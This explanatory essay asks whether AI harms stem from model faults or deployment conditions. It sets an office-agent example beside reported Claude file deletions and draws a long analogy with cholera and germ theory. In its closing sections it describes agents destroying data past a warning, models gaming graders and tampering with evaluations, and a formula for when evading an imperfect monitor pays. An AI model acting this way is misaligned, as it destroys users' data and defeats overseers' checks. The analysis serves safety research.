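# Do AI risks come from faults in AI systems or from the conditions in which they are deployed?

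## What the dispute is about

When an AI system does harm, people usually explain it in one of two ways. Some look for a fault in the system, such as a bug or a goal that its developers never intended. Others look at the conditions around it, such as what it had permission to do, who was checking its work, and how much pressure there was to put it into use. A third explanation is that many systems and organisations can cause harm together even when each is behaving normally. Doctors in the nineteenth century had a similar dispute over whether disease came from germs or from miasma, the foul air of dirty places.

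How a company explains an AI accident determines what it changes afterward. It will retrain or replace the model if it blames the model, or change access rights and procedures if it blames the conditions of deployment. The same accident can happen again after either remedy.

### The office agent

In an invented example, an office employee asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, to tidy up the customer database. Partway through, the agent sends a command to delete the customer records. The database returns a warning that the deletion is permanent, and the agent confirms the command anyway. The agent's account has permission to delete records and nobody has made a backup, so the records are lost. The office wants to know what caused the loss.

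Real agents have done much the same. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had Anthropic's Claude renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus for the term and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude got the files back only because Dropbox kept a version history that Claude could not reach. Cross also describes an incident from September 2026 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. Its instructions allowed changes only to a test copy, but it misread where the copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another. A television production seems to have fared worse than Baude. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's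 entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season.

The agent did almost the same thing to Baude's notes as the invented agent did to the customer records. The difference is that a copy of the notes existed somewhere else.

### System and surroundings

The debate relies on a handful of terms that people often use loosely.

- A model is the trained network itself. Developers can copy one model into many products, so the model inside the office agent may also be running in a chatbot and a coding tool.
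- An AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools and software that make it a working product or agent.
- The deployment environment is everything outside the AI system that shapes what its actions lead to: permissions, data, users, operators, institutions, competitors and other AI systems. In the office it includes the account's right to delete and the lack of a backup.
- A system fault is a property of the AI system, such as a bug or a bad disposition, that makes harm more likely across many settings.
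- Misalignment is a system fault in which an AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines model, system and deployment environment in much the same way. Its definition of misalignment is broader and includes conflict with the intentions or values of a particular community or of society as a whole.

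Under these definitions, one bad deletion does not establish a system fault. The office's model may ignore warnings wherever it runs, or it may have failed on one oddly worded message. Someone would have to test it elsewhere to find out. It is harder still to tell whether a fault amounts to misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve that word for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If the system did not know what its outputs would lead to, they call it a mistake. They acknowledge that their notion of knowing is "very expansive". The office's log shows a warning followed by a deletion, which is compatible with either misalignment or a mistake.

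The line between an AI system and its surroundings is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Instructions count as part of the system, and so does the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before any request. But suppose the office's own administrator wrote the prompt and included the sentence "do not stop to ask for confirmation". The vendor who sold the agent would see that sentence as something the customer did, and so as part of the surroundings, like the missing backup, while the employee who typed the request would see it as part of how the agent works. Or suppose the administrator wants to prevent deletions, and can either write "never delete records" in the prompt or remove the account's permission to delete. Both serve the same purpose, but the sentence counts as part of the system and the permission as part of the surroundings. Removing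 the permission is the stronger measure, because a model can disregard an instruction but cannot use a permission that its account lacks.

Specialists run into the same difficulty. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the software that organises its work). Google DeepMind had limited the argument to internal deployment, but the reviewers found no full account of which teams would use the model or under what oversight.

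In *AI Safety* (2026), the line between a system and its surroundings moves. The system under examination may be a bare model or an agent with its guardrails, and once engineers add another layer of monitoring, the whole assembly can become the system at the next level up. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) avoids the problem by making its safety argument about a "system-in-context". In its example of a coding agent at a robot maker, this includes the agent, its human overseers, the checks on code before it enters the product, and the physical controls on the robots. The office could describe its agent the same way, including the missing backup, and would then not need to ask whether the system or its surroundings had failed. Anyone who does want to ask that needs a convention, and this report counts instructions as part of the system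 and permissions as part of its surroundings.

### Cause, responsibility and prevention

People who ask what caused the loss often also want to know who is responsible and where the office could best have prevented it, and answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

The office lost its records only because all three conditions were present. The model would not have deleted them if it had stopped at the warning, and it could not have deleted them if its account had lacked permission. With a backup, the office could have restored them after a short interruption. There were probably earlier causes too. For example, the office may have had no backup because it had let its IT contractor go.

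Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complain that discussions of AI risk tend to stop at the last step in the causal chain. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. On this account, better vision software would not have saved the victim. The engineers had feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

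Responsibility depends on who owed what to whom. If the vendor promised an agent that halts at every warning, the office has a complaint against the vendor. If the IT manager had agreed to make nightly backups, the manager bears some responsibility despite never having touched the agent. If backups were nobody's job, their absence still helped cause the loss, but nobody is obviously to blame except whoever ran the office. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's message to Baude: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". That admission at most identifies a cause, and Claude cannot compensate anyone. Bengio and colleagues count liability for harm by AI agents among the unsolved problems for policymakers, particularly where several agents interact and it is hard to establish when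 and how the failure occurred.

The usual terms for kinds of risk add to the confusion because they already imply a judgement about blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah pointed out that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as accidents, yet people still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

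The best way to prevent a harm depends partly on what each measure costs and who is able to take it. In the office, the backup looks like the best choice because it is cheap and would also have protected against a careless employee or a failed disk, while the office has no power to retrain the model. So the best place to act may be a condition that few people would name first as the cause, and the person best placed to act may have done nothing wrong. A related legal idea, the least cost avoider principle, puts the burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor invoke it in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) when they discuss who should monitor for misuse. The best measure also depends on the harm, since a backup would not have helped if the agent had emailed the records to a stranger.

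### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and other classifications look broadly similar. Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance through fraud or cyberattacks. A malfunction occurs when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Older writing often calls malfunctions "accidents". Systemic risks come from the way widespread use of AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. Bengio and colleagues discuss two examples at length, effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean risks specific to the most capable general-purpose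 models, so "structural risk" is the safer term for risk that comes from interactions among many actors and systems, even if each one works as intended.

The office case counts as a malfunction. If a resentful employee had told the agent to delete the records, it would count as misuse. The agent's permission and the missing backup would be the same in both cases, but the category depends only on why the agent deleted the records.

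Shah and colleagues split malfunctions into misalignment and mistakes, which gives them four areas of risk, each with a "key driver". Misuse is driven by an adversarial user, misalignment by an adversarial AI, mistakes by the complexity of the world, and structural risks by incentives, culture and similar factors. They chose these areas to group risks that need similar countermeasures, and they warn that the areas overlap. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists organisational failures separately, alongside malicious use, competitive races and rogue AIs. The missing backup would fit better under organisational failures, though the paper is concerned with far larger disasters.

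Sorting AI risks by cause goes back at least to *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which separated dangers that a self-modifying AI creates in itself from dangers that reach it from outside, on purpose, by mistake or through the environment. For dangers arising after deployment, "environment" meant such things as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the hardware, not the setting in which the AI was deployed.

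*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published documents, reports that those documents attributed slightly more risks to a decision or action by an AI system (42%) than to a human one (38%). The documents placed 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before. These figures reflect what authors chose to write about and don't measure how often each kind of harm happens. The large share after deployment is not evidence that deployment conditions are to blame, since a fault introduced in training will mostly cause harm once the model is in use.

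### Three positions

According to the system-fault view, faults in AI systems best explain AI harm, and the way to prevent that harm is to find and fix those faults. The typical case is a malfunction, especially a misaligned model that would do harm in almost any setting.

*The prion theory of artificial intelligence* criticizes the view that AI risks come from faults in AI systems. It describes a "viral theory" in which the danger lies in a specific component, such as the objective or the training data, and alignment means finding and correcting that component. The critic who wrote it has the impression that most people in alignment hold some version of this theory, even when they know the explicit version is wrong. The theory applies most naturally to loss of control, but even there, Bengio and colleagues require that the system has the capability to undermine human control and that people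 have deployed it where it has the opportunity, as well as a bad disposition in the system itself.

On the environment view, the conditions of deployment best explain AI harm, and changing those conditions is the way to prevent it. The typical case is either misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses a model that works as designed, or a malfunction that does damage only because nobody limited what the system could access.

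Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. They were writing mainly about misuse and expected the argument to hold less strongly for accidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, extends the argument to cases such as a school that deploys a well-tested model without settings appropriate to the pupils' age. Safety engineers have long held similar views. Fearnley and Habli (2025) say in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that safety depends on the operational context, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson for the principle that safety is a property of the whole system, never of one component. Leveson's "system" is larger than an AI system; in the office it would include the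 people and the backup routine.

The remaining view is that harm can occur without a faulty system, because AI systems and people can each behave as intended and still produce a bad result together. The typical case is structural risk, where correcting any one participant would leave the danger about the same.

Shah and colleagues use that test to define structural risks as harms that a change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. The office is a poor example of this, because its model ignored a warning and one careful person with a spare disk could have saved the records.

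People can hold more than one of these positions at once. Shah and colleagues want to train an aligned model, then monitor it and restrict its access in case the training failed. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment context, and that finding the best place takes judgement in each case. The office has to judge whether to spend money next on a more careful agent, an account with fewer permissions or a backup.

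## How medicine explained disease by single causes and by surroundings

For most of the nineteenth century, doctors disagreed about whether epidemics came from a specific agent passed between people or from the places where they lived. They argued most about cholera, an intestinal disease that can kill within a day by dehydration. It reached western Europe in the 1830s and kept returning, often devastating one district and sparing the next.

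### Miasma and sewers

According to miasma theory, decomposing organic matter gave off vapours that made people ill. *When filth became dangerous*, a history of Swedish provincial doctors, describes how cholera gave this old theory new urgency. The theory fitted much of what doctors could observe, since fevers were most common in crowded districts that stank. It also implied that the remedy was to get rid of the filth.

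Edwin Chadwick, a lawyer and civil servant, was the chief advocate of that remedy in Britain. According to *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024), his 1842 report on the living conditions of the labouring population shifted attention from the individual to the surroundings. Chadwick wanted each city to build a single system of pipes and sewers to bring in large amounts of water and carry it out with the waste. *Edwin Chadwick*, a review of his career, credits the report with the Public Health Act of 1848, which set up local health boards.

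London's new drains emptied straight into the Thames, and several companies drew drinking water from the same river. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* concludes that this worsened the spread of cholera. Draining waste into the river was reasonable under miasma theory, because waste there fouled the air of fewer homes than waste in a cellar. American officials reasoned similarly. Beach reports in *Water infrastructure and health in U.S. cities* that until about 1880 they regarded sewage leaking into the water supply as a nuisance and sewer gas as the real danger.

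### Snow and the two water companies

The London physician John Snow had rejected the vapour explanation since 1849. He argued in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* that cholera starts in the gut and not with general illness, so patients must have swallowed something that caused it. He thought the cause multiplied inside them and left in their evacuations. It could then pass to others on soiled hands and bedding in a crowded room, or reach a whole district if it got into the water.

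The epidemic of 1854 gave Snow a way to test this. In parts of south London two companies had laid pipes down the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall company took its water from the Thames at Battersea, within reach of the city's sewage, while the Lambeth company had recently moved its intake upriver. Their customers lived next door to one another and breathed the same air. He and an assistant found out which company supplied each house where someone had died. Where the residents did not know, he tested the water for salt, because the tidal water at Battersea contained far more of it. In the first seven weeks he counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 37 among Lambeth's.

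Snow is better known for persuading a parish to remove the handle of the Broad Street pump that September. The outbreak there was already fading, so the removal is much weaker evidence than the comparison of the two companies.

*Fermenting Alvine Excretions as a Source of Disease* describes an equally telling case in Newcastle. Cholera killed 182 people per 10,000 in the epidemic of 1831, before the town had waterworks. In 1849, when the town's water came from a stream ten miles away, cholera killed 41 per 10,000. The stream proved too small, so the water company went back to pumping from the Tyne, and in 1853 cholera killed 178 per 10,000. After a public outcry the company stopped using the river, and deaths began to fall once the pipes were clear of Tyne water.

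Few people drew Snow's conclusion at the time, and an official inquiry rejected it. Also in 1854, the Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini identified a comma-shaped organism as the cause of cholera. *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* gives the belief in bad air as one reason Pacini's work went unnoticed.

### Koch's postulates and healthy carriers

Germ theory holds that particular microorganisms cause particular diseases. The German physician Robert Koch established this for anthrax in 1876, the first time anyone had proved that a bacterium caused a disease, according to *The making of a controversy*. Bacteria are found almost everywhere, however, and sceptics could reply that the ones in a sick animal were there by chance or had arrived after the illness began. Koch's postulates were a set of tests meant to answer them. In their usual form they require four things:

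1. The organism is present in every case of the disease and absent from healthy individuals.
2. Investigators can isolate it from a patient and grow it in a pure culture.
3. The culture produces the disease in a healthy animal.
4. Investigators can recover the same organism from that animal.

*How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention* restates the underlying idea in logical terms. Koch took the germ to be both necessary and sufficient for the disease, meaning that nobody fell ill without it and everybody who had it fell ill.

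Cholera did not fit Koch's four postulates. He followed an epidemic to Egypt in 1883 and then to Calcutta, and in 1884 he announced that he had grown a comma-shaped bacillus from patients' stools and had not found it in unrelated cases of diarrhoea. This satisfied two of the postulates, but he could not give laboratory animals the disease. Some healthy people then turned out to carry the bacillus, so Koch had to drop the requirement that it be absent from them. He could still claim that the bacillus was necessary for cholera, but not that it was sufficient.

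The best-known carrier was Mary Mallon, a New York cook who had no symptoms of typhoid. *Invisible epidemics* recounts that she infected many people, several of whom died. Officials isolated her for about 26 years in all. Because an infected person could stay well, the presence of the germ no longer explained who became ill. *Typhoid and the Military in the Early 20th Century* describes how carriers led bacteriologists to move from hunting microbes to tracing people and surveying the places where they lived and worked.

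### Pettenkofer and the Hamburg epidemic

Max von Pettenkofer, professor of hygiene in Munich, had been pressing that last point for decades. He accepted that cholera involved a germ, *x*, but thought it harmless until it met a local condition in the soil, *y*, which he linked to the groundwater level. Only together did he think they produced *z*, the poison that made people ill. His theory explained why travellers brought cholera to cities such as Lyon without starting an epidemic, which simple contagion did not explain. *Cholera* (1873), a survey of the German debate, notes with some unease that his views were by then directing research in Europe and India. He had changed his mind on several points, and critics were attacking the groundwater hypothesis.

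In October 1892, aged 73, Pettenkofer drank a culture of Koch's bacillus and had only mild diarrhoea. His colleague Rudolf Emmerich repeated the experiment and became more unwell but recovered. Pettenkofer took this as proof that the germ did nothing without the right soil. The two men's survival shows that swallowing the bacillus need not cause severe cholera, but it is not evidence that soil matters, because a strong stomach, earlier exposure or a weakened culture would explain the result equally well.

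Better evidence had come from Hamburg a few weeks earlier. Cholera killed about 8,600 people there in 1892, or roughly 13 in every 1,000, according to Richard Evans's history *Death in Hamburg* (1987). In Altona, a separate town that had grown into Hamburg's suburbs, it killed about 300, or roughly 2 in every 1,000. Both took their water from the Elbe. Hamburg drew its water upstream of the city and did not filter it, while Altona drew its water downstream, after the river had received the sewage of nearly 800,000 people, but filtered it through sand.

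The boundary between the two supplies ran along a street. An 1893 column, *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, reports that cholera was rampant in the houses with Hamburg water, while those across the road with Altona water had no cases. Two sides of one street have much the same soil, groundwater and air, so neither Pettenkofer's theory nor miasma could explain the difference. Investigators traced a later flare-up in Altona to a filter that had frozen and stopped holding back bacteria. Something similar had happened in London in 1866. In an address also titled *Cholera*, a speaker recalled that an East London company's engineer insisted nothing about the supply had changed. On the third day of the inquiry, the words "pump and repair" turned up in the company's books. Because one pump was out of order, the company had begun sending the district unfiltered water two days before the outbreak.

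The cholera epidemic in Hamburg settled the argument about how the disease spread in Koch's favour. But a sand filter protected Altona, and this was the kind of change to the surroundings that sanitary reformers had always wanted. It did not require treating people to kill the bacillus or finding the carriers.

### Pellagra and stomach ulcers

After germ theory was accepted, doctors sometimes blamed infection for diseases it didn't cause. Pellagra, which causes a rash, diarrhoea and dementia, became epidemic in the American South in 1906. A December 1915 notice, *Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra*, put the toll for 1915 at 75,000 cases and at least 7,500 deaths. The early victims were mostly in asylums, prisons and orphanages. Because they lived so close together, most doctors assumed the disease was infectious, although attempts to transmit it to animals and human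 volunteers had failed.

Joseph Goldberger of the Public Health Service took over the investigation of pellagra in 1914. He noticed that staff never caught the disease, even in the worst institutions, according to *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*. Staff and inmates shared buildings but ate different food. Goldberger arranged for two orphanages and another institution to replace their maize-based diet with one that included meat, milk and vegetables. The sick recovered and the healthy stayed well, according to *Pellagra*, a history of the disease.

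Goldberger then tried to produce pellagra through diet. Eleven convicts at a Mississippi prison farm agreed to eat a restricted diet, mostly of cereals, in return for their release. After five months, six of them had the characteristic rash. An *Editorial* (1915) in an Atlanta medical journal pointed out that the farm had never had a case before and that the volunteers had somewhat better housing than the other convicts, so dirt was an unlikely explanation. In 1916 Goldberger, his wife and several colleagues injected themselves with patients' blood or swallowed patients' excreta, and none of them developed pellagra.

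Many physicians remained unconvinced. *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) records sharp disagreement at a meeting of southern doctors. One of Goldberger's colleagues read out the diet that had tended to produce the disease and said it was almost exactly what every poor person in the South ate. He added that Goldberger did not claim diet was the only cause. The explanation announced in 1915, a shortage of protein, was close but not quite right. In 1937 biochemists identified the missing nutrient as niacin, a vitamin that the body can also make from one component of protein.

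Stomach ulcers are the opposite case. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them on stress, diet and excess acid. They advised rest and bland food, and later prescribed drugs that reduce acid. The drugs healed most ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped treatment.

In Perth, Australia, the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples, where most experts thought bacteria could not survive. He and the physician Barry Marshall examined 100 patients and found the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers (those just beyond the stomach). In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. His experiment partly met Koch's third postulate, but it did not show that removing the bacterium would cure anyone.

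The stronger test was a trial that Marshall, Warren and colleagues published in 1988. They randomly assigned 100 patients with duodenal ulcers and the infection to different treatments, some of which included an antibiotic. Ulcers healed in 61% of patients who still had the bacterium after treatment and 92% of those who had got rid of it. Over the year after healing, 84% of the healed ulcers in the first group returned, compared with 21% in the second.

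Neither pellagra nor ulcers can be fully explained by surroundings alone or by a germ alone. Pellagra is caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin, although poverty determined who went without it. Most people infected with *H. pylori* never have an ulcer, and common painkillers such as aspirin cause ulcers in people without the infection. In both cases, doctors were wrong about what to change. Isolating pellagra patients would not have given them the niacin they lacked, and a calmer life did not rid ulcer patients of the bacterium.

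### From the triad to the web of causation

By the middle of the twentieth century, epidemiologists were teaching a model that combined both explanations. The epidemiological triad attributes disease to an agent, a host and an environment. In cholera, the agent is the bacillus, the host is a person whose stomach acid may or may not kill it, and the environment includes the water supply. A change to any of the three can start or end an epidemic. Pettenkofer's formula had a similar structure, but he chose the wrong environmental factor.

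The triad suits infections better than heart disease or cancer, which have no obvious agent. In their 1960 textbook *Epidemiologic Methods*, Brian MacMahon, Thomas Pugh and Johannes Ipsen proposed a "web of causation" instead, in which many factors influence one another as well as the disease. They concluded that preventing a disease does not require understanding the whole web, because cutting one strand may be enough. Snow had recommended cleaner water without knowing what was in the dirty water. Kenneth Rothman later gave the idea a stricter form with his component causes, conditions that produce a disease only in combination.

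In her 1994 paper "Epidemiology and the web of causation: has anyone seen the spider?", the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger objected that the web shows how factors connect but not who or what put them there. It also treats every factor as the same kind of thing, so a person's diet and a country's housing policy are both just strands. In practice, she argued, researchers then concentrate on the strands closest to the individual, which are the easiest to measure and treat. On her view, a web for pellagra would need to explain why so many southern families could afford little besides maize. Her objection is strongest against how people used the model, since a web can include wages or land ownership.

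In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and another does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain why a disease is common in one population and rare in another. He compared London civil servants with Kenyan nomads. Inheritance may explain much of the difference in blood pressure between people within either group. But high blood pressure was common among the civil servants and almost absent among the nomads, and explaining that difference requires looking at how each group lived.

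A study confined to one population can miss a cause that everyone in that population shares, even if it kills many people. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, research would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would not distinguish the sick from the healthy.

Rose's distinction also affects prevention. Doctors can find and treat the people at highest risk, or governments can try to lower everyone's risk a little. The second approach often prevents more disease, because many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk. Its drawback is that almost nobody can tell it helped them, which Rose called the prevention paradox.

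### What lowered death rates

Death rates in western cities fell sharply between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries. Thomas McKeown, a British professor of social medicine, pointed out that most of the drop in deaths from tuberculosis and several other infections came before effective drugs existed. This suggests that medical treatments based on germ theory were not the main cause. McKeown credited rising living standards, above all better nutrition.

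McKeown settled on nutrition as the explanation largely by ruling out the alternatives. That argument is weak if he underrated one of them, and later critics thought he had underrated sanitation. Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, writes that subsequent research has largely discredited his conclusions, though people still debate the question he raised.

Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, tried to measure the contribution of sanitation by studying 13 American cities that began filtering and chlorinating their water in different years between 1900 and 1936. They compared cities that had begun with cities that had not yet done so, and concluded that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total deaths and three-quarters of the fall in infant deaths.

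In the statistical model, the combined effect of filtration and chlorination on total death rates was −0.13 on a logarithmic scale, which means that rates were about 12.2% lower than they would otherwise have been (e<sup>−0.13</sup> ≈ 0.878). Death rates fell by 30% over the period, so the estimated effect equals about 41% of the decline (12.2 ÷ 30). The original paper gave 43% because Cutler and Miller had divided 0.13 by 0.30 without first converting the logarithm, a mistake they corrected in an *Erratum*.

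D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees found more serious problems when they reanalysed the data. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline* (2022), they found that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12% in their own sample of 25 cities. No other measure they studied, including chlorination and sewage treatment, appeared to have contributed. The estimates for total deaths now vary widely.

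| Estimate | Share of the fall in total deaths due to clean water |
|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller, original | 43% |
| Cutler and Miller, after correcting data mistakes | 38% |
| Same 13 cities, with the method Anderson and colleagues prefer | about 19% |
| Anderson and colleagues, with further corrections and more cities | 8–14%, not statistically significant |

Part of the gap comes from errors in the data. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019) found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts were wrong. Correcting them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths by about two-thirds, and Cutler and Miller accepted the correction.

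The disagreement over total deaths is mostly about how many people lived in each city. Calculating a death rate requires a population figure, and the census counted people only once every ten years. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used official rates, which were based on the assumption that cities were still growing as they had in the previous decade. Detroit was growing much faster. Its official rate for 1917 was 1,894 deaths per 100,000 people, but estimating its population from the censuses before and after gives a rate of 1,405. Using census-based estimates throughout reduces the estimated effect of filtration by more than a third, even in Cutler and Miller's own model.

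In *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”*, Cutler and Miller (2020) reply that neither method is clearly better, because nobody recorded yearly migration. But the later census makes the official figure hard to defend, at least for Detroit. They have a better case on dates. Anderson and colleagues date Philadelphia's filtration to 1906, but the city opened its plants between 1902 and 1909, and by far the largest opened last. The result also depends considerably on how years in which a city filtered for only some months are treated.

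Beach thinks the average effect of filtration is the wrong thing to look for. Filtration mattered a great deal in Pittsburgh and much less in Cleveland, which had mostly dealt with the threat by other means. Chicago did not filter until 1947, by which time deaths from typhoid had fallen by over 99%. The average effect across such cities can be small even if every city needed clean water. Beach estimates that better water explains 20 to 40% of the fall in deaths between 1900 and 1940.

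Research on the towns around Boston supports his caution. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin found that safe water and sewers together reduced child deaths there much more than either did alone, and accounted for about a third of the fall between 1880 and 1920. Gallardo-Albarrán found a similar pattern in Germany, where waterworks did little to reduce mortality in cities without good waste disposal, but studies of Switzerland and Finland did not find one. From all this work, he estimates that water and sewers reduced infant mortality by roughly 10 to 30%.

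The low estimates do not show that McKeown was right, since they leave most of the decline unexplained and do not measure the effect of nutrition. They also start in 1900, when death rates had already been falling for decades. In NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, Anderson and colleagues say they plan to examine the nineteenth century next, including the sewers cities built then.

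### Useful remedies from mistaken theories

Cities built many of those sewers and waterworks because of miasma theory. According to Beach, one reason they wanted abundant clean water was to wash filth from streets and homes and so prevent the vapours. They also wanted it for putting out fires. Water from a distant, cleaner source protected the people who drank it, whatever the reason for piping it in. Pettenkofer did not believe that drinking water spread cholera or typhoid, but he campaigned for sewers and a clean water supply in Munich to keep the soil healthy, and typhoid there declined sharply.

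These remedies worked because bad smells and dangerous bacteria often had the same source, so removing one removed the other. The theory was no help when water looked and smelled acceptable but carried cholera, and a city that judged its water by those standards had little reason to pay for sand filters. Filtration became common only after germ theory explained what the sand removed.

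## The case for locating the risk in the AI system

People who hold the system-fault view hope that if they can identify a fault in a model, its developer can correct it before the next deployment goes wrong. They make four main arguments: a faulty model carries its fault into every product that uses it; current training methods tend to produce such faults; some models behave far worse than others in identical conditions; and a capable agent can get around the restrictions people place on it.

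### One model in many products

The model inside the office agent may also be running in thousands of other offices. Suppose it confirms a destructive command despite a warning once in every 10,000 tasks. An office that gives it ten tasks every working day would average one such error about every four years, and would probably blame bad luck. If 100,000 offices use the model this way, there will be about 100 errors every working day, a pattern that only the developer could notice.

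Correcting a model also protects every office that uses it, including those with nobody to look after their computers, whereas a backup protects only one office. The developer could retrain the agent and the office could not, which may be a reason to put the burden on the developer under the least cost avoider principle.

The argument depends on there being one fault to correct. Claude deleted Baude's lecture notes and Claude Code deleted 48,000 project files, but the second error involved an unusual kind of Windows link, so the two incidents may have little in common besides the name "Claude". A shared fault also does more damage in some products than in others, since a tendency to ignore deletion warnings is harmless in a product that cannot delete anything.

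### How training can reward the wrong behaviour

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. As Field (2026) summarises in *'Sock puppets'*, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that this kind of training gives a model an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

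Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it reflects his worries about weak security at AI companies and immature governance as well as about faulty models.

It begins with the difficulty of measuring what a developer wants. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for cases where training leads a model to an unintended solution that earns a high reward. The office agent could have learned to ignore warnings like this:

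1. The developer wants an agent that tidies databases well. Nobody can inspect millions of practice runs, so the developer writes an automatic check that counts the duplicate records left at the end.
2. The model attempts each practice task many times, and its attempts vary. Sometimes it stops at a warning and asks what to do. Sometimes it confirms the warning and deletes everything that looks like a duplicate.
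3. The attempts that go straight through the warning score higher on average, because the others often remain unfinished. The check does not register that some of the deleted records were unique.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It has no information about why an attempt scored well.
5. After many rounds the model confirms warnings as a matter of course. It goes on doing so in a real office, where no one is keeping score.

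This can happen even if the model is not aiming for a high score, as long as the shortcut turns up occasionally and scores better than honest work. More capable models are likely to find more shortcuts, so the problem may persist as models improve.

Penalising bad behaviour during training is the natural response. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses what happens when an agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training can favour breaking the rule whenever that brings more reward on average, after penalties. In a simple version, let *r* be the reward for success, *p* the chance of success if the agent breaks the rule, *q* the chance if it obeys, *d* the chance that the monitor catches a violation, and *c* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

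(*p* − *q*) × *r* > *d* × *c*

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for success and loses 2 points if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It succeeds 90% of the time when it breaks the rule and 50% of the time when it obeys, so breaking the rule gains an average of 0.4 points before penalties. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the average penalty is 0.6 points, and the agent scores higher by obeying. At a 10% detection rate, the average penalty falls to 0.2 points and breaking the rule scores higher.

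A larger penalty would again make violations less rewarding than compliance, except for violations that the monitor never catches, but it would also increase the reward for hiding them. Further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, so Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe. This analysis identifies the behaviour that the reward favours, but a particular model may have learned something else.

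Models behave this way in experiments. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation function. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the agent's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites this result in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) and adds that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

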